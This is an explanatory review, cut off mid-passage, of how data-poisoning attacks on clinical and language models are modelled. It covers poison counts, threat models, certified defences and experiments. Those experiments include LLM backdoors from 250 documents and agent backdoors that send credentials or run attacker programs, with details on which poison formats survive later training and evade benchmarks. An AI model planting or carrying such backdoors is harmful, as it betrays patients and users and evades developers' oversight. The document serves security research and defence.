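# How data-poisoning attacks on clinical AI are modelled: how many records an attacker needs, and what access

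## Poisoned records, triggers and how an attack is measured

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker plants altered or invented records in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns behaviour its developers did not intend. Clinical models are exposed to this because their training data come from scans, notes, test results and reports that many people create and edit during everyday hospital work.

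Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that 100 to 500 poisoned records are enough for an attack, whatever the size of the dataset, and that someone with ordinary hospital access could plant them. If they are right, collecting more data does not make a hospital network safer, and the possible attackers include staff who have never touched the training system. Both the number of records and the access required depend on definitions that differ from study to study.

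### From the scanner to the training set

The route a single chest X-ray takes into a database shows where a false record could enter. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) documents this route for 377,110 X-rays from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The route is roughly as follows.

1. **Scanner.** The machine captures the image and often writes text, such as the patient's orientation and the time, straight into the pixels. Nobody can recover the unmarked picture afterwards. Anyone who altered the image at this point would leave no clean original to compare it with.
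2. **Archive.** The scanner sends the file to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores medical images. A person who can write to the PACS could add an image or replace one.
3. **Report and label.** A radiologist writes a report, and a second hospital system links it to the image. Two rule-based programs later search the report's text for 14 labels, such as pneumonia or fracture. The label therefore comes from the words, and an edit to the report could change it while the image stays as it was.
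4. **Export.** The researchers black out dates and patient identifiers, adjust brightness and contrast, and save the image as a JPEG. Someone with access to the exported files could change image and label together.
5. **Split.** Of the exported images, 368,960 go into training. The other 8,150 serve for validation and testing, and teach the model nothing.

Johnson and colleagues built a research dataset, so their account ends there. A hospital with its own model also uses new images from the PACS in the next round of training, then replaces the old model with the retrained one. Abtahi and colleagues assume such a loop in their hypothetical attack on a pneumonia detector.

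The labels produced by this route are already noisy. When a radiologist checked 687 reports, chosen to include plenty of disease, the software's "no finding" label was right only 38% of the time, though its detection of pneumonia mentions was right 93% of the time. A wrong label is therefore no sign of an attack. The image and label also come from different people, so an insider who can add an X-ray but cannot change its report has to work with whatever label the radiologist's words produce. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes the label, the input, or both. Researchers call an attack "clean-label" when every poisoned record still carries a label that a human would accept. The US standards institute NIST (2025) considers this the more realistic assumption, and adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned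 records.

### Backdoors and untriggered attacks

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues built one for chest X-rays in *Explainability Matters* (2021). Their poisoned training images paired the trigger, a patch of 1 to 16 black pixels, with a disease label of the attacker's choice. The poisoning left the model's performance on ordinary X-rays about the same, but the model predicted the chosen disease when the patch was present.

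NIST points out that a backdoor attack requires control of data both during training and when the model is in use, because the attacker has to get the trigger into the patient's image.

An attacker who uses no trigger does not have to alter the model's inputs after training, because the aim is to make the model behave differently on ordinary inputs. NIST's taxonomy covers several versions of this attack. Availability poisoning degrades the model for everyone, while targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen cases. Subpopulation poisoning falls between the two. It affects all inputs that share some feature, and the number of poisoned records needed is proportional to the size of that group.

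Abtahi and colleagues use the term "backdoor" for a scenario in which a pneumonia detector misses the disease in certain demographic groups. But if the attacker adds nothing to those patients' X-rays, the attack is untriggered in the sense used here. The number of poisoned records needed for an attack triggered by an artificial patch of pixels may therefore not apply to it.

Poisoning also differs from attacks on a finished model. In an evasion attack, someone alters one input, such as an X-ray, so that a sound model misreads it. A malicious prompt to a language model works similarly. Both leave the model unchanged, so the next clean input gets a normal answer. Poisoning changes the model's parameters, so the fault persists for every patient who fits the pattern until someone removes it.

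In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers and found that some authors use "poisoning" only for changes to the data, while others also use it for tampering with the training procedure. Fendley and colleagues call the latter model poisoning. It requires far more control than a hospital employee normally has, although an institution that takes part in joint training may have it.

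### Count and rate

The poisoning count is the number of poisoned records in the training data. The poisoning rate is their share of the total. In the notation of *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), M poisoned records among N give a rate of M/N. For 250 planted images:

- in a training set of 10,000 images, the rate is 250 / 10,000 = 2.5%;
- in a training set of 1,000,000 images, the rate is 250 / 1,000,000 = 0.025%.

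The count is the same, but the rate is a hundred times smaller. If success depends on the rate, and the attacker needs 2.5% in both cases, they would have to plant 25,000 images in the larger dataset, which would be hard for one person to do unnoticed. If success depends on the count, 250 images are enough in both cases, and the larger dataset only makes the poison harder to find. Most of the argument about dataset size is over which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

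Neither number measures how much of a single label is poisoned. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a clean-label backdoor on several collections of photographs. The attack needed 20 poisoned images, a rate of 0.04%, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. On a larger set called IN-100, it used 520 images, or 0.4%. A clean-label attack draws its poisoned images only from the category it targets, so if the hundred categories in IN-100 are of about equal size, 520 images make up some 40% of one category. In a hospital dataset, where some diagnoses are rare, the poisoned share of the relevant label could matter a good deal more than the poisoned share of the whole dataset.

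### How researchers measure success

The basic experiment compares a poisoned model with a clean one. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the researchers first train each model on clean data as a baseline, then train it again on data poisoned at rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. They test every version on an unmodified test set and on a second one in which images from outside the target category carry the trigger.

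The first test measures clean performance, which is how well the model does on ordinary inputs. The second measures the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. An untriggered attack has no trigger to add, so the targeted inputs are the cases the attacker cares about, such as scans from one group of patients.

If a backdoor ruined a model's performance on clean data, the developers would notice and discard the model. Nwadike and colleagues measured clean performance by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their clean model scored 0.846 and their model with a nine-pixel trigger scored 0.851, so routine validation would not reveal the backdoor. By contrast, an attack meant to degrade the model for everyone necessarily lowers clean performance, and NIST observes that ordinary performance monitoring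 usually catches the drop.

The attack success rate depends on how success is defined. In Fendley and colleagues' definition, the attacker supplies the success condition, and the rate is the average over the test cases. Nwadike and colleagues counted a success when the model gave the target disease a probability above a chosen cut-off in a patient who did not have it. With a cut-off of 0.6, the poisoned models scored practically 100%. The clean model, which had never seen a trigger in training, scored 57% with the same cut-off and 27% with a cut-off of 0.9. These are the highest values reached during training, averaged over four runs, and they varied widely. Still, a reported success rate of 60% on this measure would mean almost nothing without the clean model's score for comparison.

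### What a minimum count depends on

The number of records an attacker needs is the smallest number of poisoned records at which the attack success rate reaches some threshold while performance on clean data stays acceptable. That number has no meaning until at least three things are fixed.

**The success threshold.** An attack's success rate usually rises with the amount of poisoned data and then levels off, so the minimum an attacker needs depends on the success rate the analyst requires. It also depends on what counts as a single success. In the poisoned X-ray models with a trigger in the centre of the image, at the weakest point in their training, the attack succeeded 99% of the time under the 0.6 cut-off and 67% under the 0.9 cut-off. An analyst who required 90% would therefore count the attack as successful only under the 0.6 cut-off.

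Making a model respond to a conspicuous patch is a different task from making it misread one particular image, or all images of one kind. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-ran a well-known untriggered attack that aims at a single image. It worked 92% of the time, but only 7% of the time when they mirrored the target image left to right. This sensitivity matters in clinical use because a patient's next scan is never pixel for pixel the same as the last one.

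**The training procedure.** Schwarzschild and colleagues also reproduced a clean-label backdoor attack in one of its original set-ups, where it succeeded 86% of the time with 500 poisoned images. In a standardised test on the same collection of photographs, with the same number of poisoned images, it succeeded 1% of the time. The test kept the poisoned images closer to their originals and used more common types of network. Other attacks were also fragile. Standard data augmentation, which shows the model randomly flipped and cropped versions of its training images, cut one attack's success rate from 88% to 19%.

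Dataset size also belongs on this list, though its effect is harder to state. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success changed considerably, with no consistent trend across attacks. They concluded that the percentage alone is a poor measure of what an attacker can do. That is a good argument against relying on the rate, but it doesn't show that the count alone is a good measure. In the 500-image comparison, the outcome went from 86% to 1% while the count stayed the same.

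A published minimum also depends on which attacks people have tried so far. Yang and colleagues achieved a success rate of 95.72% with 20 images, on the same collection of photographs where 500 images had achieved almost nothing in the standardised test six years earlier. The set-ups differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but better attack design can clearly lower the minimum. Experiments can also overstate the minimum by not testing small enough doses. A study whose lowest dose is 5% would plant 50,000 images in a dataset of a million, so it could not show that 250 were enough.

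### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model describes the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, what the attacker can reach, and what data the attacker can change. Two of the attacks above are broadly similar but differ on nearly all of these points.

| Part | Nwadike and colleagues: chest X-ray experiment | Abtahi and colleagues: hypothetical PACS attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any image with the trigger gets a chosen disease label | The model misses pneumonia in chosen demographic groups |
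| Knowledge | The dataset, but not the training settings | The general type of model |
| Access | The training dataset, before training starts | The PACS, during routine data collection |
| Ability to change data | Adds triggers and sets labels, on 40% of training images | Adds 250 to 300 images to a million |

The last row is the most important. The experiment uses 112,120 medical images, but its attacker poisons tens of thousands of them and also writes the labels. The hypothetical insider plants a few hundred, and Abtahi and colleagues do not specify how those images are labelled. The experiment therefore shows that a chest X-ray model can learn a backdoor, but not whether a few hundred images from a hospital archive would be enough to teach it one.

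An attacker's knowledge of the system matters because many attacks tailor the poisoned records to a particular model. NIST describes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, and grey-box attackers, who fall in between. Three of the four attacks that Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network differed from the one used to design the poison. The number of poisoned records a white-box attacker needs is therefore a worst-case figure, and hospital staff rarely have white-box knowledge.

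Researchers disagree most about who has the access needed to poison training data. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security risks in healthcare AI, says that clinicians and nurses can query a model and alter its inputs, but names cybercriminals as those who can poison its training data. Abtahi and colleagues say that staff can poison the data while doing their normal jobs.

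## Theory: when the number of records matters and when their share does

A larger dataset dilutes some poisoning attacks and has almost no effect on others, depending on whether the clean records counteract the change the attacker wants.

### When the rate decides

Suppose a hospital computes an average blood pressure from n true readings, and someone adds k false ones, each d above the true average. The average then rises by kd/(n + k).

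If an attacker adds 250 false readings, each 50 mmHg too high, to 10,000 true ones, the average rises by 12,500/10,250, or about 1.2 mmHg. Adding them to 1,000,000 true readings raises the average by only about 0.01 mmHg. To raise it by 1.2 mmHg, the attacker would need 25,000 false readings, which is the same poisoning rate as before. They could also use 250 readings that are each about 4,900 mmHg too high, but even a crude range check would reject those.

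Every true reading counts towards the average and so dilutes the effect of the poisoned ones. The same is true of anything a model learns from most of its records, such as how common pneumonia is overall.

### When the count can decide

A backdoor with a rare trigger is different, because the model learns little about the trigger from clean records, which don't contain it. The calculation below illustrates this with a very simple model, which real networks only partly follow.

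The model multiplies each feature of an image by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of disease. One feature, the trigger, equals 1 when the patch is present and 0 otherwise. Only the k poisoned records contain the patch.

1. The program takes a batch of B records and works out, for each record, how a change in each weight would reduce the error. This quantity is the gradient.
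2. It averages the gradients over the batch and moves each weight by the average times a step size, s.
3. It repeats this until it has gone through the whole dataset E times. Each pass is called an epoch.

A clean record has a 0 for the trigger feature, so it adds nothing to the gradient for the trigger's weight. A poisoned record with gradient g moves that weight by s·g/B each time it comes up. There are k such records and each comes up E times, so the total push is about

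E · k · s · g / B.

The total change in the trigger's weight per epoch does not depend on the size of the dataset. In a larger dataset, each batch contains fewer poisoned records on average, but there are proportionally more batches. With 250 poisoned records and batches of 32, a training set of 10,000 has about 0.8 poisoned records per batch and 313 batches per epoch. A training set of 1,000,000 has 0.008 per batch and 31,250 batches. In both cases, poisoned records contribute to the trigger's weight 250 times per epoch. With four epochs, a step size of 0.1, an average gradient of 0.5 per poisoned record, and gradients averaged over each batch, the weight increases by about 1.6. This multiplies the odds of the attacker's label by nearly five, which would raise a probability of 10% to about 35%.

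### What brings the rate back

This cancellation depends on several assumptions, and dataset size matters again when any of them fails.

The push depends on the number of poisoned records, rather than their share, only if the number of epochs stays fixed. If the developers train for a fixed number of steps, T, a larger dataset gets fewer passes and the push becomes T·k·s·g/n, which depends on the poisoning rate, k/n. With epochs fixed, larger batches weaken the push unless the developers raise the step size to match.

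Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In a large dataset there are more steps between one poisoned record and the next, so the trigger's weight has longer to fade. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a decay coefficient of 0.0002 in their benchmark. In the example above, with the gradient held at 0.5, that coefficient would reduce the push from 1.56 to 1.54 in the dataset of 10,000, and to about 0.57 in the dataset of a million.

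Finally, the trigger must be absent from clean records. If it resembles a marker that appears on one real scan in a thousand, a dataset of 10,000 scans has 10 correctly labelled ones that train the model to ignore the marker, and a dataset of a million has 1,000. Ten such scans are negligible against 250 poisoned records, but 1,000 are not.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove a version of this last point for a single poisoned record. In their attack on a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction in the space of possible inputs and plants one record of length r along it. The attack works with high probability if

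r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here R is an upper limit on the length of the clean records, τ limits how closely any of them lines up with the chosen direction, and C sets how lightly training penalises large weights. If the clean records don't overlap with the direction at all, τ is 0, n vanishes, and r only has to exceed 1/√C. If they overlap even slightly, the required length grows with the dataset. With τ at 0.01, the planted record has to be more than 100 times R for n = 10,000, and more than 10,000 times R for n = 1,000,000. (Weight decay causes no trouble here because their training objective adds up the errors instead of averaging them, so the penalty on weights matters less and less as data accumulate.)

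An X-ray whose pixels have a fixed range could not be that extreme. But the condition is sufficient and may be far from necessary. Peinemann and colleagues found that much smaller records worked on real datasets, including one on Parkinson's disease. They did not study whether anyone would notice the record. To set off the backdoor, the attacker also has to add a multiple of the record to a later input, which a routine insider usually could not do.

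A count that doesn't depend on n can still be large. Peinemann and colleagues describe an earlier bound for linear classifiers in which the number of poisoned records grows with the number of input features divided by the error the attacker will tolerate. For 1,000 features and a 5% error, that is about 20,000 records, ignoring constant factors.

### The exposure argument

Abtahi and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned records matters because a model trains on each one repeatedly. Over 3 to 5 epochs, 250 records provide 750 to 1,250 exposures, which they consider enough to embed the behaviour regardless of the amount of clean data.

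Their figure is E·k, the first part of the push derived above, and leaving out n is correct for a rare trigger. But E·k also leaves out the step size, the batch size and the gradient, so the same 750 exposures can give a much larger push in one training run than in another. This means no fixed number of exposures is enough for every training run.

The argument can be checked directly against one of the two papers they cite for it, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single epoch, so it saw each poisoned record once. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned records, whether the training set had 1,000 records or 100,000. Repetition was therefore unnecessary,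 and far fewer than 750 exposures were enough.

Other results from Souly and colleagues show how far the simple formula holds.

- **Step size.** When they cut the step size to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned records needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The formula gets the direction right, but it predicts a sixteenfold rise and the actual one was four and a half.
- **Crowding.** Packing many poisoned records into the same batch raised the number needed, where the formula predicts no difference. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. They don't expect realistic attacks to be dense enough for this to matter.
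- **Later clean training.** After a further 100,000 clean records, a fine-tuned backdoor had almost disappeared. In the simple model, clean records would have left the trigger's weight alone.
- **Dataset size.** Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results and found that the number needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. In the formula for GPT-3.5, going from 1,000 to 100,000 records adds only about five poisoned records. The fit is rough, and they warn that other formulas could match the same data.

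So for an artificial trigger, a nearly constant count is a good approximation, though exposures alone don't explain why. The other paper Abtahi and colleagues cite, by Schwarzschild and colleagues, adds little support because its dataset-size experiment held the poisoning rate fixed rather than the count.

The argument is weakest for the attack that Abtahi and colleagues use it to explain, in which a pneumonia detector misses the disease in certain demographic groups. Suppose the targeted group makes up 10% of patients, and 5% of its X-rays show pneumonia. A dataset of 10,000 X-rays then contains about 50 correctly labelled pneumonia cases from the group, and 250 poisoned images would outnumber them five to one. A dataset of a million contains about 5,000 such cases, which would outnumber the poisoned images twenty to one. The features that identify the group appear in all of those clean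 images, so training on them counteracts the poison. NIST likewise observes that subpopulation attacks need poison in proportion to the size of the group. An attacker might find a more effective way to use 250 images, but counting exposures is not evidence that one exists.

### Attacks aimed at a chosen model

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives a theorem that allows both kinds of attack to be compared on one scale. It applies when the model is convex, a simple class that includes support vector machines, and the attacker knows all the clean data and the training procedure.

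The attacker first chooses a target model that behaves as they want. They then train a model on the clean data, find the possible record on which it does worst compared with the target, add that record to the training data, and start again. After T added records, the remaining gap between the trained model and the target is at most

(α(T) + L_target − L_clean) / (γT),

where L_target and L_clean are the total errors of the target model and of an unpoisoned model on the clean data. The term α(T) grows slowly with T, and γ is a constant for the given target and task.

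L is a total, so a difference in error per record adds up across the dataset. If the target model's error is 0.01 higher per clean record than the unpoisoned model's, the total difference is 100 for a dataset of 10,000 and 10,000 for a dataset of a million, and the attacker needs roughly a hundred times as many records to get equally close to the target. If the target behaves exactly like the unpoisoned model on clean records and differs only when a trigger is present, the difference is zero at any dataset size. In this setting, the number of poisoned records needed grows with the dataset to the extent that the attack changes the model's behaviour on clean records.

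The formula gives a number of records that is enough to produce the chosen target model. Suya and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of added records needed to produce it. The bound helps show how close an attack is to the best possible one. It is less useful for judging a hospital's safety, because an attacker who wants missed pneumonias doesn't need one exact model, and a different model that misses the same patients may take fewer records.

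### Guarantees from partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains a guarantee that holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet, by changing how the model is trained.

One defence assigns each training record to one of many groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the record. It trains a separate sub-model on each group, and the sub-models vote on every new input. Each planted record is in only one group, so it can corrupt at most one vote.

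Suppose 1,000 sub-models classify an X-ray, and 620 vote for pneumonia and 380 against, a gap of 240. Each planted record can corrupt one vote, taking it from the leader and giving it to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. An attacker therefore needs about 120 planted records to reach a tie, and fewer cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. The exact limit is 119 or 120, depending on how the system breaks ties. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one sub-model's training group and the new version may enter another, so the vote is safe against only about 60 altered records.

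*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers inputs containing a backdoor trigger only under the extra assumption that the trigger doesn't already fool a model trained on clean data.

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, small CIFAR-10 photographs and German road signs. The third column below gives the number of added or removed records that the vote provably withstands on at least half of the test images.

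| Training data | Sub-models | Records withstood | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 60,000 images | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Digits, 60,000 images | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| Road signs, 39,209 images | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |

The guarantee can never exceed half the number of sub-models, so a defender wants many of them. But adding sub-models leaves less data for each, and on the harder CIFAR-10 images the loss of accuracy soon outweighs the gain. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record to train several sub-models in a planned pattern, though the trade-off between the guarantee and accuracy remains.

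That tension would be severe for rare diseases. If a hospital divided 10,000 scans among 1,000 sub-models, each would train on ten scans, and most would have no examples of a condition that affects one patient in a hundred. With a million scans, each sub-model would train on 1,000, including about ten that show the condition. A larger dataset does protect the hospital here, because it allows a vote among more sub-models. An ordinary model trained on the same million scans has no such guarantee.

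A hospital that trusts its images and doubts only the labels could get a much stronger guarantee. In a variant of the method, every sub-model learns from all the images without their labels, then from the labels in its own group. With 1,000 sub-models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the predictions for at least half of the test images against 392 changed labels, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%. This variant would suit a hospital defending against an insider who can edit reports but not scans. It offers no protection against someone who adds images to the PACS.

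For a given model, the smallest number of records that can change the answer lies between these guarantees and the minimum counts from attack experiments, and the gap can be wide. A guarantee of 9 means that no attack with 9 records or fewer can change the answer, but 10 may not be enough. A measured minimum of 250 means that one particular attack succeeded with 250 records, and a better attack may need fewer.

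The two numbers also usually describe different models. Yang and colleagues' backdoor worked on CIFAR-10 with 20 images, but they did not attack Levine and Feizi's voting system, so the 20 can't be compared directly with the 9. The guarantee applies to one input at a time, while an attack success rate is an average over many. A pneumonia detector could have a wide margin on an obvious case and none on a faint one.

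### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that the number of poisoned records the best possible defence can tolerate depends on how hard the task is to learn. If the most efficient learning method needs m clean records to get a particular input right, then by their conjecture no defence can tolerate more than N/m poisoned records in a training set of N, up to a constant factor.

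Intuitively, if N/m of a dataset's N records are poisoned, a random sample of m records will contain about one of them, so a learner may not get enough clean data to learn the task. If an input takes 1,000 clean records to learn, the limit is around 10 poisoned records in a dataset of 10,000 and around 1,000 in a dataset of a million.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture only for three simplified problems, though they offer a more general argument for it. They assume a strong attacker, who knows the distribution of the clean data and can remove records as well as add them. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is already close to the best defence, provided that its sub-models learn efficiently. To test this, they gave the sub-models better data augmentation. The number of poisoned records the vote could withstand roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on road signs,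 while accuracy stayed about the same.

The conjectured limit, a rate of 1/m, is compatible with the finding that 250 documents are enough at any dataset size, because the conjecture concerns the best possible defence and ordinary training isn't designed to provide one. An earlier result that Wang and colleagues summarise even implies that a defence should be possible whenever the amount of poisoned data grows more slowly than the dataset, as a constant count does. The constant count therefore reflects how people currently train models, and better training could in principle change it.

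For rare cases, however, a large dataset may do little to help even the best defence. In one of the three problems that Wang and colleagues solve, the inputs have nothing in common, so a model can only get an input right if it has seen that input before. However large the dataset, the attacker only has to overwhelm the few clean copies of the input they are targeting. Real diseases share features, so records of one can teach a model something about another. But if a million records contained only 20 examples of a rare presentation, and the rest taught the model little about it, a few dozen poisoned records might be enough to change the diagnosis.

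## Experiments on general language models

Most direct evidence that a fixed number of poisoned records can be enough for an attack comes from language models. Souly and colleagues ran the largest set of experiments, and several 2026 studies have tested how far their result extends.

### Seventy-two models trained from scratch

The first and longest stage in training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text, which made eight combinations of model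 and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, three times at each number, for a total of 72 models.

The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers had the models continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable each successive token is, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for random text. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

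In a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents, the bottom of Abtahi and colleagues' range. With 250 it worked at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The smallest model was the least affected by 250 documents, according to Anthropic's published charts, whereas the largest should have been the hardest to poison if dilution mattered here.

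Model size and dataset size rise together in this comparison, so larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples could be offsetting the dilution of the poisoned documents. The runs on half and double the usual text help to separate the two effects. In the 600-million-parameter model, the backdoor took hold after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents in all three datasets. But those datasets differ only fourfold in size, and a hospital might keep the same network while its archive grows a hundredfold.

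### A second behaviour, and fine-tuning

Making a model produce gibberish is relatively easy, because any collapse in its output counts as success. Souly and colleagues therefore tested a more specific behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point, using an intermediate version that its developers had published. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, runs that had seen the same number of poisoned records had similar attack success rates.

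In another test, they trained Pythia on several batches made up entirely of poisoned records. About four batches were enough for the attack to work, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 or 142,000 clean batches. But each batch held 1,024 records, so four batches contained about 4,100 poisoned records, far more than 250. The crowding effect described earlier probably explains much of the gap. The study that made the 250 figure famous found it for only one behaviour and one way of mixing the data.

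The fine-tuning runs are closer to the hospital's situation because they kept the model fixed and varied the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that it would normally refuse, but only if the trigger followed the request. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. They used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and the attack success rate again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned ones.

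The attack worked best when the poisoned records were spread evenly through the data. It mostly failed when they all came at the end and the step size shrank during training. Developers usually shuffle their data, so an attacker would normally get the favourable order without arranging it.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of behaviours, and they caution that more complex ones might need more poisoned data. Two later studies planted backdoors in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer.

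In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model so that, from a chosen year onwards, it added a command that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. Across 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when those examples made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. It showed no steady trend with the poisoning rate, so the count again mattered more, but the minimum was several times higher than 250. Chance played a large part near the threshold, where four runs with the same mix of data had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. The number of clean examples varied only from 795 to 3,181, so the study can't show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would be enough in a dataset of a million.

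Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then gave the models the later training that turns a text predictor into a working agent. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, or about 500,000 short documents. The agent had 32 attempts at each request, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command. Against the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded 92.7% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5% of the time when it was a string of rare characters. On a single attempt, the rates were about 51% and 2%.

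Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs. With 2,500, the best of four finished agents reached 1.4%. Their documents were about 200 tokens each, against 1,680 in Souly and colleagues' study, so it is fairer to compare 2,500 of Hu's documents with 250 of Souly's. Each set comes to roughly half a million tokens. That amount of poison reliably produced gibberish in Souly's study but almost never produced the malicious command in Hu's.

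With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, the final success rate was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest. Each model had a different amount of clean text, but neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poisoning rate explains that order. These were single runs, and three runs of the largest model at the full dose ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The minimum number of poisoned documents needed for this behaviour is therefore unknown, as is how that minimum changes with the size of the dataset.

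Models also differ in susceptibility in ways that are hard to predict. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked well in most of them, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet that model was the easiest to train to comply with harmful requests.

### What later training removes

Further training on clean data may weaken a poisoned model's backdoor even if the developer doesn't know it is there. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining Pythia on clean text, the backdoor that made it switch to German faded slowly. How quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though the backdoor had started at nearly 100% success in every version.

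Training that directly contradicted the planted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, the researchers trained the models on German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia a larger set brought it close to zero. But the researchers knew which behaviour to correct, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose the examples so well. Souly and colleagues also say they did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic later training.

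Hu and colleagues did test this, at the 0.1% poisoning rate. After pretraining, they trained their models on clean data in three stages: fine-tuning on example tasks, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the attack success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate rose after fine-tuning because the model had by then learned the format in which an agent receives requests. On standard benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the poisoning.

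The result depended heavily on how the poison was written. Documents that stated the malicious rule in plain prose, as if describing normal practice, led to the 92.7% figure, while those that demonstrated it in sample conversations led to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but leaves intact what the model has learned as fact.

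*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean fine-tuning greatly weakened backdoors in software-engineering agents, but later reinforcement learning could preserve the weakened backdoors and sometimes strengthened them.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where clean data makes an attack work. This contradicts the assumption behind all of the arguments about dilution, that clean data either weakens an attack or makes no difference.

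In the main experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the new model answered 72.0% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't. Training longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

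Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of attribution. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Linking German to the task takes a smaller change to the model, so training favours that link, and the behaviour doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the hidden influence of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They describe the strength of the resulting backdoor with a simple regression model:

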